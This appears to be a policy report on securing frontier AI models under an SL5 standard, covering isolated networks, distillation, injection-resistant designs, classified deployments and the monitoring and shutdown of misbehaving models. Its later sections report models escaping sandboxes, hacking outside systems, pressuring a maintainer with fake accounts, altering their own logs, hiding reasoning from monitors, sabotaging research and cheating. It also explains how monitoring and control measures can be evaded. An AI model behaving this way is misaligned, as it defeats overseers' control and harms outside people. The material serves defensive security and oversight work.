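| Main danger in inputs | Poisoned datasets and imported code | Instructions hidden in documents that users upload | Jailbreaks by the users themselves |
| Can an attacker see what works? | Rarely, without an insider | Only through a spy or a compromised computer | Yes, with many attempts |
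| How a distiller gets answers | Someone smuggles them out | A spy collects them, or someone steals stored answers | Fraudulent accounts |

Answers are safest on the developer's own network because they don't normally leave it. Inputs are the larger problem there. Research needs datasets and software, so the network takes in the most outside material, and its AI agents can act on what they read.

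In a closed group, the risk of distillation depends mainly on how many questions each person may ask. A spy who took ten pages of answers each working day would need about 90 years to collect as much as DeepSeek did. With an unlimited account producing 50 tokens per second around the clock, the spy could do it in five weeks.

The office's stored answers are a more attractive target. At ten pages a day each, 2,000 employees would take 11 working days to accumulate as much text as DeepSeek collected. Distillers already buy records of other people's conversations with AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Everyday office questions make poorer training material than prompts chosen for training, but an agency would still have to guard its stored answers almost as carefully as the developer guards the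 model.

A public service has neither of these advantages. The operator can limit each account, but a distiller can open more. The operator also can't hold many suspicious prompts for human review without losing customers.

### Designs that don't rely on spotting the attack

A site can avoid some of the detection problem by accepting only **narrow input formats**. If a field can contain only a date, a number or a choice from a list, nobody can write an instruction in it. Flood planners could submit river levels and rainfall this way, but they couldn't ask about an unexpected event or give the model a report to read. A less restrictive option is to accept plain text but no images, audio or video. The site then has fewer detectors to build, but the model can't look at maps or photographs, and prompt injection still works because it needs only text.

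A **separate model for untrusted text** is more flexible for sites that have to read outside documents. A weaker model in the staging area reads the document and fills in a form, and only the form goes to the covered model. An injection might make the weaker model enter false information, but that model has no tools and no access to the sealed network. The form must not include a free-text summary, because the summary could carry the attacker's instructions to the covered model. The drawback is that the covered model never reads the document itself, which is often what a site needs it to do. The weaker model may leave out an odd detail that would have changed the conclusion.

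Alternatively, the covered model could read the document but have **no power to act**. Each document gets a new session with no tools and no access to other files, and the answer goes only to a person. A hidden instruction could still distort the answer, but it couldn't affect anything else unless the person acted on that answer. This would suit an analyst comparing a hundred reports, though all the reports would have to go into one session, where a single malicious report could affect the whole comparison.

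It would be too restrictive for automated research, where agents have to run code. For that work, the developer could keep agents that run commands away from recently imported text. These agents would work from material the company had already screened and studied, so they would fall somewhat behind the outside literature.

The usual proposal for outgoing text is to release only summaries. The SL5 draft suggests removing the model's reasoning to save bandwidth, which also makes distillation harder. But users lose the steps they would need to check an answer, and the protection is only partial. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one using the exact reasoning and the other using summaries. The copy trained on exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training,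 it was ahead only when both copies used the most computing power tested, and the copy trained on summaries was ahead at lower settings.

Even a one-word answer can be useful to a distiller. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade work against a list of criteria, and a developer can use such grades to train its own model. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam et al.) describes the general problem that the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. For a closed group, limiting how many questions each person can ask would probably hamper users less than shortening the answers, because an analyst can work with a few hundred answers a day, while the larger distillation campaigns collected millions.

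## What do models already running on isolated networks show?

US agencies have run advanced language models on networks with no internet connection since 2024. These deployments show that a model can answer questions behind an air gap, and they give some idea of what its users go without. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can protect the weights from a top state attacker, because the government built the networks to protect its own data and at least some of the models were also running on ordinary commercial servers.

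### The known deployments

Microsoft opened the earliest of these services in May 2024, as Manson reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024). The company put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud network that only the US government can reach, for intelligence agencies working with top-secret material. The project took 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. The service went live before the agencies had tested it and accredited it, or formally approved it for their data. Nearly everything known about it comes from one Microsoft executive, William Chappell. The Stack, a trade publication, also covered the launch but relied on Chappell's account and on Manson's report for Bloomberg.

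Anthropic's Claude followed in late 2024 on a platform run by the data-analysis company Palantir, cleared for information up to "secret", according to Scientific American. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses, but doesn't say how many people use the models. Claude was the only commercial chatbot on classified networks in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relays a Reuters report from that month.

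That can only be true of the military's own networks, because an OpenAI model was already running on a classified network elsewhere in government. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 for researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages.

In 2026, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products off military systems after a contract dispute in which the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said that users of Maven, the military's data and targeting system, preferred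 the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. That comparison deserves some caution because the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

| Users | Network | Model | Running by | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Top secret | Based on GPT-4 | May 2024 | About 10,000 potential users |
| Military and intelligence staff | Up to secret on Palantir's platform | Claude, later Claude Gov | Late 2024 | None |
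| Three nuclear weapons laboratories | Classified, level not stated | OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 2,560 combined CPU-GPU chips, shared with other work |
| Military users of Maven | Classified | ChatGPT and Grok | September 2026 | None |

More companies have permission to run AI on classified networks than have a documented service there. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Google's agreement doesn't show that its Gemini models were already answering classified questions. Gemini does run on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, but that platform handles unclassified work (Military Times, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, 2026). The platform's 1.7 million users therefore aren't evidence about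 isolated networks, although the platform helps in estimating how long approvals take.

### What the deployments prove

Inference needs no internet connection, because accelerators work the same way on an isolated network. Los Alamos ran one of OpenAI's strongest models of the time on such a network.

It is harder to judge how willingly people accept the restrictions. Microsoft's figure of 10,000 is the number of people who could have used the service, and no agency appears to have published how many did. Intelligence analysts also had no model with fewer restrictions for their secret documents, so even heavy use would show only that an isolated model was better than none. The Pentagon's behaviour is better evidence of demand. In early 2026 it was pressing AI companies to offer their models at every level of classification, and it replaced Claude when it could have gone without a model.

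All of these users belong to closed groups that already worked in guarded buildings under strict rules. A business customer used to a model that can search the web might react very differently.

Nobody has reported a theft of model weights from any of these networks, which is only weak evidence that they are secure. While o3 was running at Los Alamos, OpenAI was also serving it to paying customers over the internet. A foreign state that wanted the weights had an easier target in OpenAI's commercial systems, so the laboratory's defences may never have faced a serious attempt at theft. A model that existed only on classified networks would be a better test, though outsiders might never learn whether its weights had been stolen.

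### Impact Level 6 and what SL5 adds

The Pentagon rates cloud services by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers secret information, whose disclosure could seriously damage national security, as Knox Systems, a government-cloud vendor, explains. The level a service needs depends on the customer's data, not on the model's value to a thief, so a frontier model that reads only public documents doesn't need an IL6 network. Even a small open model that anyone can download needs one if it reads secret documents.

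The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of SL5's security controls, divides IL6 into four parts: FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the government's general programme for approving cloud services; FedRAMP+, the Pentagon's supplement to it; CNSSI 1253, a set of rules for national security systems; and an overlay for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on IL6, but they haven't yet published a control-by-control mapping, so any comparison of the two is provisional.

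| | Impact Level 6 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main asset | The customer's information, up to secret | Covered models, the research behind them, and their inputs and outputs |
| Who approves the site | The government | The developer's own security chief or site security manager |
| Who vets staff | The government | The developer |
| Defence against large outgoing transfers | General controls, such as watching for unusual traffic | A hardware output cap as well |
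| AI accelerators | General hardware rules | Memory that the host can't read, and encrypted links between chips |
| Software next to the weights | Approved software | Only tested and signed code, with no interactive coding |

Operators of IL6 networks defend against foreign spies, and measures that stop someone from taking out a few secret pages should also make it hard to take out a terabyte. The larger difference from the SL5 draft is inside the network, where thousands of cleared people and many other systems may share an environment with the model server. The SL5 draft puts a second boundary around the weights, so an attacker who has taken over an analyst's computer still has to get past the output cap.

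Government networks have two advantages over a private company's SL5 site. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest a private company can come to government clearances, and they aren't sure it is enough. They also require commercial-grade encryption devices between sites, while noting that the government and its contractors can get higher-grade devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified. A government site that added Weight Enclaves to its existing network might therefore be more secure than a company's SL5 site.

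The developer would still have to trust that site with a copy of the weights. Anthropic's role in military deployments ends once it has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled largely for the company. After that, Anthropic can't see users' prompts, change the model or switch it off. The Pentagon had called the company a security risk partly because it feared a hidden way in, but it backed away from that claim in court. This independence suits a military customer, but a developer trying to reach SL5 would have to rely on the customer and its cloud provider to protect the model as carefully as the developer does.

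### What users lose

Chappell described the GPT-4 service as static, because the model could read files but not learn from them or from the internet. The restriction was partly deliberate, since Microsoft didn't want the model to absorb one user's secrets and reveal them to another. It also meant that the model's knowledge stopped at its training date.

Operators can make up for much of this by giving the model documents to read. A classified network already holds intelligence reports and sensor data that aren't on the public web, and one-way links can keep bringing in material from less secret networks. An analyst on such a network may have plenty of current information about a military exercise but be unable to check a shop's opening hours or a software manual. Copying selected websites across each night would help with the manual, but someone has to decide beforehand which sites to copy.

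Outside tools are harder to replace. Some can run inside the network once someone has installed them and obtained approval. If a tool depends on another company's servers, the operator has to find a version that runs locally or do without it.

Users also lose some of the developer's help. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that its ordinary commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. In military deployments, Anthropic can't see the prompts, so it would learn about a similar fault only if the customer reported it. If the fault were in the model itself, the customer would need a different model.

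OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which OpenAI will run its own safety software in the classified cloud, update the classifiers that check how people use the model, and send engineers with security clearances to help the government. The agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. OpenAI published these terms when it signed the deal, and there is no independent account of how they work in practice. They would give users better support than a model left on its own, but each additional engineer with access is a possible insider threat, and someone has to inspect every classifier update.

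### Getting an update inside

A public service can switch to a new model in minutes. The route into a US military network is longer:

1. The developer trains a complete replacement, because a deployed Claude model can't receive small updates as ordinary software does.
2. The developer hands over the new weights. For Los Alamos, an OpenAI representative carried the o3 weights in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to a passage from the news site Vox that Teun van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong.
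3. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model's security. They also give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers.
4. The Pentagon approves the model for operational use.
5. The operator installs it and checks that the programs built around the old model still work.

The published durations are long, though they measure different things.

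| Change | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft builds its isolated GPT-4 service | Late 2022 to May 2024 | 18 months, before accreditation |
| Anthropic obtains a top-secret facility clearance | Not stated | 18 months |
| Los Alamos goes from agreement to announced service | January to August 2025 | 7 months |
| Los Alamos goes from receiving the weights to announced service | May to August 2025 | About 3 months |
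| OpenAI brings ChatGPT to the unclassified GenAI.mil | 9 February to 31 August 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| The Pentagon replaces Claude on classified systems | 5 March to 10 September 2026 | 6 months for about 90% |

Los Alamos National Laboratory was also moving Venado to a classified network during those seven months, so the model wasn't the only reason for the wait. OpenAI's original plan called for "o1 or another o-series model", which allowed the switch to the newer o3. Even so, by the time the laboratory announced the service, the public had been using GPT-5 for three weeks.

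The GenAI.mil case suggests that approval can take months even without an air gap. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan to add ChatGPT to the platform in February. In June, the company expected to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it launched eight weeks late. The NSA and the Pentagon's information systems agency are involved in security testing for the platform, though nobody has said publicly what caused the delay.

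Existing infrastructure helps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes part of Anthropic's head start to a partnership between Amazon and the intelligence agencies that began in 2013 and prepared Amazon's cloud for classified material. Microsoft had to develop its approach from scratch.

All of these cases are first installations or changes of supplier. Replacing one version of Claude Gov with the next should be quicker, because the contracts, machines and clearances are already in place. No operator appears to have published how long such a replacement or an urgent patch takes.

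If the vendor of the serving software discovers a dangerous flaw, someone outside the network has to obtain the fix, check that it is genuine and carry it across. A team inside then tests it on a spare machine before installing it on the main ones. Outside attackers can't reach the flaw over the internet in the meantime, so the operator has more time than a public service would. An insider or a malicious file might still exploit it.

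Hurrying the review is risky too. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified network and then act differently once moved to a classified one. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) relays this warning from a *WIRED* investigation. The Pentagon is trying out AI agents that handle some of the paperwork for software approvals (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). That could save time without weakening the tests, if paperwork causes most of the delay.

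If a model turns out to be faulty, an operator can't wait months for a replacement. It could disable the affected feature, change the model's standing instructions or return to an older version. The best precaution is probably to keep several approved models on the network, so that users can carry on when one has to come offline. Michael called the Pentagon's past dependence on a single model a mistake, and wanted several mainly because the leading company changes so often. In an SL5 facility, though, each extra covered model would be another set of weights to protect.

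### Why agents lose more than chat users

Chatbots work fairly well on isolated networks because the user can do much of the retrieval by finding documents and pasting them in, then read the answer and decide what to do next. The Pentagon told Congress that an Army corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete set of orders for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The corps used an unclassified network, but drafting from files the staff already have would work much the same way behind an air gap.

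An agent does the fetching itself, so it depends on a connection at almost every step. To repair a program, it might read the code, look up an error message, download a missing software library, run a test and try again. If each step has a 95% chance of needing only what is available inside the network, a one-step chat question succeeds 95% of the time, but a task with 20 independent steps can be finished without outside help only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Raising the chance for each step to 99% raises the figure for the whole task to 82%, so a nearly complete set of local tools is much more useful to an agent than a half-complete one.

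One US official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered no API, so the official couldn't build agents or connect the model to an email inbox. This is a single anonymous estimate about an unclassified platform whose limits come from policy and unfinished software, but it shows how much a model's usefulness can depend on its connections to other systems. Edwards reported more than 100,000 "custom AI agents" on the same platform two months earlier, but these are probably assistants that people set up within the chat service, with little ability to act outside it.

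Administrators have reason to grant those connections slowly. *WIRED* reported that an Accenture contractor had linked a personal coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months, with administrative access, and that the agent appeared to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. On an air-gapped network, the agent could not have sent anything to an outside website, but it could still have damaged whatever it could reach.

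How much an agent loses on an isolated network therefore depends on how much of what it needs is already there. The air gap will repeatedly hinder a government agent that has to combine secret files with fresh public information. An AI company's research agent has its code, test machines and results on the same sealed network, so it would mainly lose access to new papers and software libraries.

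## How would an isolated model be monitored and contained?

A research agent on its developer's sealed network has much the same access as a trusted employee, so the developer has to catch any misbehaviour from inside the network. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft includes some tools for this, such as traffic accounting and two-person approval, but no plan for using them on the model itself. Incidents in 2026 suggest that an air gap would keep a misbehaving model from reaching outsiders directly, but that monitoring what it does inside the network is getting harder.

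### The model as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned or compromised model as an insider threat and say that later versions of the standard will probably address it more directly. For now, the draft relies on defences against human attackers. The output cap works equally well against a model, but staff vetting doesn't work at all, because a model has no personal history to check. The draft asks employees for a background form based on the government's and adds interviews with referees for the most sensitive jobs.

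A developer can test a model before deployment, but the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research.

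Unlike a human spy, a model may also run as thousands of copies at once, all with the same weights, so a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them. Two-person rules work because two employees rarely share a secret loyalty. They would provide much less protection if both approvals came from copies of the same model.

A model could do a great deal of harm without escaping its isolated environment. In a risk report on its own models, Anthropic describes how a model could use its access to sway an organisation's decisions or insert security flaws into critical code. The company rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

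### What models did when they had a connection

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had turned off its cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts in a failed attempt to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

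*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. This is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because they would read an innocent explanation for a harmful act.

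Other incidents began with faulty isolation. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems four times because a testing partner had left an internet connection open, though the models had been told there was none. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's models went further, breaking out of their test environment and then hacking the AI company Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*.

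The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to the model persisting past obstacles when it should have stopped. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

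None of these actions could have reached an outsider from a sealed network. Many of them happened in hacking exercises with safeguards turned off, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a model would act this way in ordinary use.

The evidence about barriers inside a network is less reassuring. AISI built a hardened imitation of a company network, with separate zones for office work, administration and research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra gained administrative control of the research zone in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No security team was watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. A Weight Enclave would have a much narrower entrance than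 this network, but the wider SL5 Network, where agents run their experiments, would resemble it more closely. The test is a good reason to monitor the SL5 Network's permissions and passwords.

### Who reads what, and where

Developers typically have one AI model monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. If the monitor finds something suspicious, it can trigger an automatic block or alert a person. On a sealed network, the monitor and the people who act on its alarms have to be inside it too.

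The SL5 draft mentions several kinds of record, but leaves open who would read most of them. One possible arrangement for research agents is:

| Record | Who or what reads it | Where it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | A monitoring model reads everything; security staff read what it flags | A log server on the SL5 Network, outside the Weight Enclave |
| The model's reasoning | A monitoring model inside the enclave | Inside the enclave, except for short flagged passages |
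| Commands and code that agents run | A monitor that can block each command beforehand | A server that the agents' machines can add to but not edit |
| Amount and timing of outgoing data | A counter in the output-cap hardware; security staff see the totals | A device on the outer side of the cap |
| Operations on the weights | The two people who approve them, and later an internal auditor | A separate log with both signatures |

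The draft requires tamper-evident logging only for the repeated checks that accelerators are running approved code, but the technique would suit all five records. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the server should also send its latest hash over a one-way link to a separate device. Hashes can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written, so an agent must not control the machine that writes its log. This precaution seems necessary because, according to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work.

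Some actions need a check before they happen. Anthropic built a classifier to detect a model aggressively probing or trying to leave its test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic monitors most other internal agent use afterwards, from records. An SL5 developer would want the check before execution on the confined machines where agents run their own code, because the draft lets that code run without full human review.

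Storing these records is easy. If 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens per second, they produce about 4.3 billion tokens a day, or about 19 gigabytes of text, and a year of it would fit on a few drives. But a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through only about 160,000 tokens. Reading everything would take about 27,000 people, so a machine has to select what people read.

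After its July incidents, Anthropic did this kind of sifting on 481 million transcripts, looking for signs of internet access (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years. The search found nothing new of similar severity, but an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a whole set that contained a fourth incident.

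Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer.

Two-person approval can cover only a few decisions. The draft requires at least one custodian with the highest clearance to take part in operations on the weights, and suggests dividing a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. If 1,000 agents each ran one command a minute, requiring joint approval for every command would mean 1.44 million approvals a day. It would make more sense to extend the rule only to decisions that weaken the other controls, such as giving an agent wider permissions, changing a monitor or releasing work from the network.

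### When the monitor can't read the question

The draft's encryption keeps a compromised host computer from reading a user's question, but a monitor running on the host can't read it either. A spy among the approved users could then ask the model for help with sabotage without anyone noticing.

There are several ways round this conflict:

- **Read the question before encryption.** A gateway on the SL5 Network checks each request and then encrypts it for the accelerator. This is simple, but the gateway holds everyone's questions in readable form, which makes it a target.
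- **Run the monitor on the accelerators.** The monitor reads the question inside the protected area and sends out only a verdict. Attestation, part of the confidential computing that already protects the weights, can show users exactly which monitor is reading their questions. The drawback is more code next to the weights.
- **Keep a locked record.** The system stores each question encrypted, and two people must agree to unlock it. Investigators can then find out what happened, but nobody can stop it as it happens.

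The gateway is probably enough for the developer's own staff, who have little reason to expect privacy from their employer on such a system. But the draft lists the legal limits on staff monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question, and its example of a remote office is in San Francisco.

A government agency's questions may themselves be secret, and the developer's reviewers may not have clearance to read them. Running the monitor on the accelerators, with the agency's own staff handling the alarms, would suit the agency better. But the developer would then depend on the agency to report its own misuse, which a developer might not accept after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

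### Reading the reasoning before it disappears

The draft suggests stripping a model's reasoning from its answers, which would save bandwidth. If an agent writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, sending both under a cap of 470 tokens per second takes about 12 seconds. Sending only the answer takes about one second, so 11 times as many answers can get out.

It also removes the most informative record, the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found in tests that reading this reasoning could be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only the model's actions and outputs. A monitor inside the enclave should therefore read the reasoning before it is removed, and the enclave should keep a copy for investigators. Only the monitor's verdicts and a few flagged passages need to leave the enclave. A 2,000-token passage would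 take about four seconds to send under the cap.

The monitor uses computing power, although reading text takes less than writing it, as with inference verification. Staff also could not adjust the monitor immediately when they noticed a new kind of misbehaviour, because every change would need testing and signing first.

It isn't clear how long reasoning will remain this useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 gives the main results:

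| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | Up to about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2); 32% (an unidentified model code-named DERWENT) |

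In the sandbox test, researchers told the models to get out of a restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs and got out unnoticed in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. A developer with strong internal barriers can therefore expect its monitors to perform better than the 45% figure suggests, because a model has to take more actions, and more conspicuous ones, to get past those barriers.

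The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

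Careless training could make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks harmless may learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally used the model's reasoning this way in a fraction of its training runs, and it changed its classifier for training environments to avoid teaching models to evade it. In an SL5 facility, training and serving both happen in Weight Enclaves, so the developer would need a strict rule to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the training data.

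### Stopping the model

Version 0.1 has no procedure for shutting down a misbehaving model. Isolation should make one easier to design, because all the running copies are in a few known enclaves. The response could start by blocking a single command, then escalate to ending the task, cutting agents off from their test machines, and halting the model. Finally, the accelerators could erase the keys that unlock the weights. The mechanism for the last two steps has to be out of the agents' reach, and a physical switch is the easiest way to ensure that.

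According to the general government control reprinted in the draft, dual approval can be a risk when a situation calls for an immediate response. Any one person on duty should therefore be able to stop the model, but restarting it should require two people.

The harder decision may be how long to leave the model off. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its July incident. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, once it had added tighter internet controls and live monitoring. A two-month pause would be very expensive for a company whose whole research programme ran on one covered model, and its managers would be tempted to restart early. An older approved model on the same network would let some of the work continue.

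### What the air gap leaves open

An air gap limits what a model can reach, but that still includes the people inside. Mythos 5 had to invent accounts to pressure a stranger, whereas a model on a sealed network talks to its developer's staff all day with their approval, and some of them can change its permissions. It could argue, perhaps correctly, that a restriction is delaying important work. A developer could require that a person make any request to loosen a control, give written reasons, and submit it to a colleague who hasn't discussed it with the model.

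Sabotaged research is harder to notice than an attempted escape, because a failed experiment looks much the same whether or not the failure was deliberate. In AISI's sabotage tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, and its outputs were much more often misleading when compared with its reasoning. The later Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either. Milder dishonesty is common. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat on its tasks, and models often didn't mention this in their reasoning or reliably admit it when asked.

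The developer can repeat some experiments with different people or a different model. Suppose an agent falsifies 20 results out of 1,000. If the developer repeats 100 experiments chosen at random, there is about an 88% chance that they include at least one false result. If the agent falsifies only the one result that matters most, the chance drops to 10%. The developer therefore always needs to repeat the experiments behind major decisions.

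The air gap also offers no protection once work leaves the sealed network. If a model plants a flaw in a program and an employee carries the program out for use in a product, the flaw reaches the internet even though the model never had a connection. Version 0.1 lacks a release procedure, which would need to check outgoing code as carefully as incoming data is checked in the staging area. A reviewer could test the code on an isolated machine and have a model from another developer look for flaws. For the most critical programs, people could write their own version from the same specification and compare the results.

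### Auditors and emergencies

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides AI oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Outsiders often help with audits and investigations, and isolating a model slows both.

In a Red Zone, an outside auditor without the draft's highest clearance would need a constant escort, who would log everything the auditor did. The auditor's software would have to pass through staging, and any software that needed the weights would also have to be tested and signed. Taking evidence out would be just as difficult. Sending the reasoning from 141,000 transcripts, at 20,000 tokens each, out of the enclave would take ten weeks under the stricter cap. Working on site is more practical, but it limits how many auditors can take part and how often they can come.

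Outside scrutiny is worth this trouble. While collecting material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found the transcripts its first search had missed. An SL5 facility would need outsiders even more, because under the draft the company's own security staff certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

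Some information could leave the isolated system without much risk. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators of how well monitors can still follow their models' reasoning. Two people could check a page of such figures before releasing it. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's measurements unless an auditor could repeat them inside.

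Isolation gives responders some extra time in an emergency because it limits how far the damage can spread. Anthropic's response to its July incidents gives an idea of how quickly a connected company can act. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on a Thursday, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, had identified three incidents by Friday and notified the affected organisations on Monday. A sealed site could search its own records just as quickly, but it could not give outside specialists remote access or download a new tool. It would therefore need to clear a few outside responders in advance and keep their equipment on its network.

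A connected model's mistakes can also take months to discover. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't find out until 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal. On a sealed network, no outside organisation could notice such a mistake and complain.

Investigators would also need a capable model to search the records, just as Anthropic used Claude. In a sealed facility, the strongest model available may be the one under suspicion. The developer should therefore keep a second model on the network, from a different training run, and give it no access to the first model's logs until an investigation begins.

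## What would it cost, and could it be ready in time?

Nobody has published a full budget or building schedule for an SL5 site. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a US national programme by Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, has the closest thing to a price. It puts full-scale facilities at tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but SL5 is mainly meant to protect automated AI research, which some forecasters expect in 2027.

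### What takes longest

The building would probably take the longest. Red Zones have to follow parts of Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken, soundproofed shell. The rules ban windows unless a safety code requires them, and pipes and cables that pass through the shell must leave no gaps. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. Racks that run covered models also need enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

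Architects have to plan for most of this before construction starts. The think tank IAPS, in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, argues that building security in is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be added later at all. But Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled which parts of ICD 705 should apply, which they say depends on whether a company wants to stop only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, misbehaving models and the loss of research secrets. A builder can't price the shell until the company decides which of these threats to protect against.

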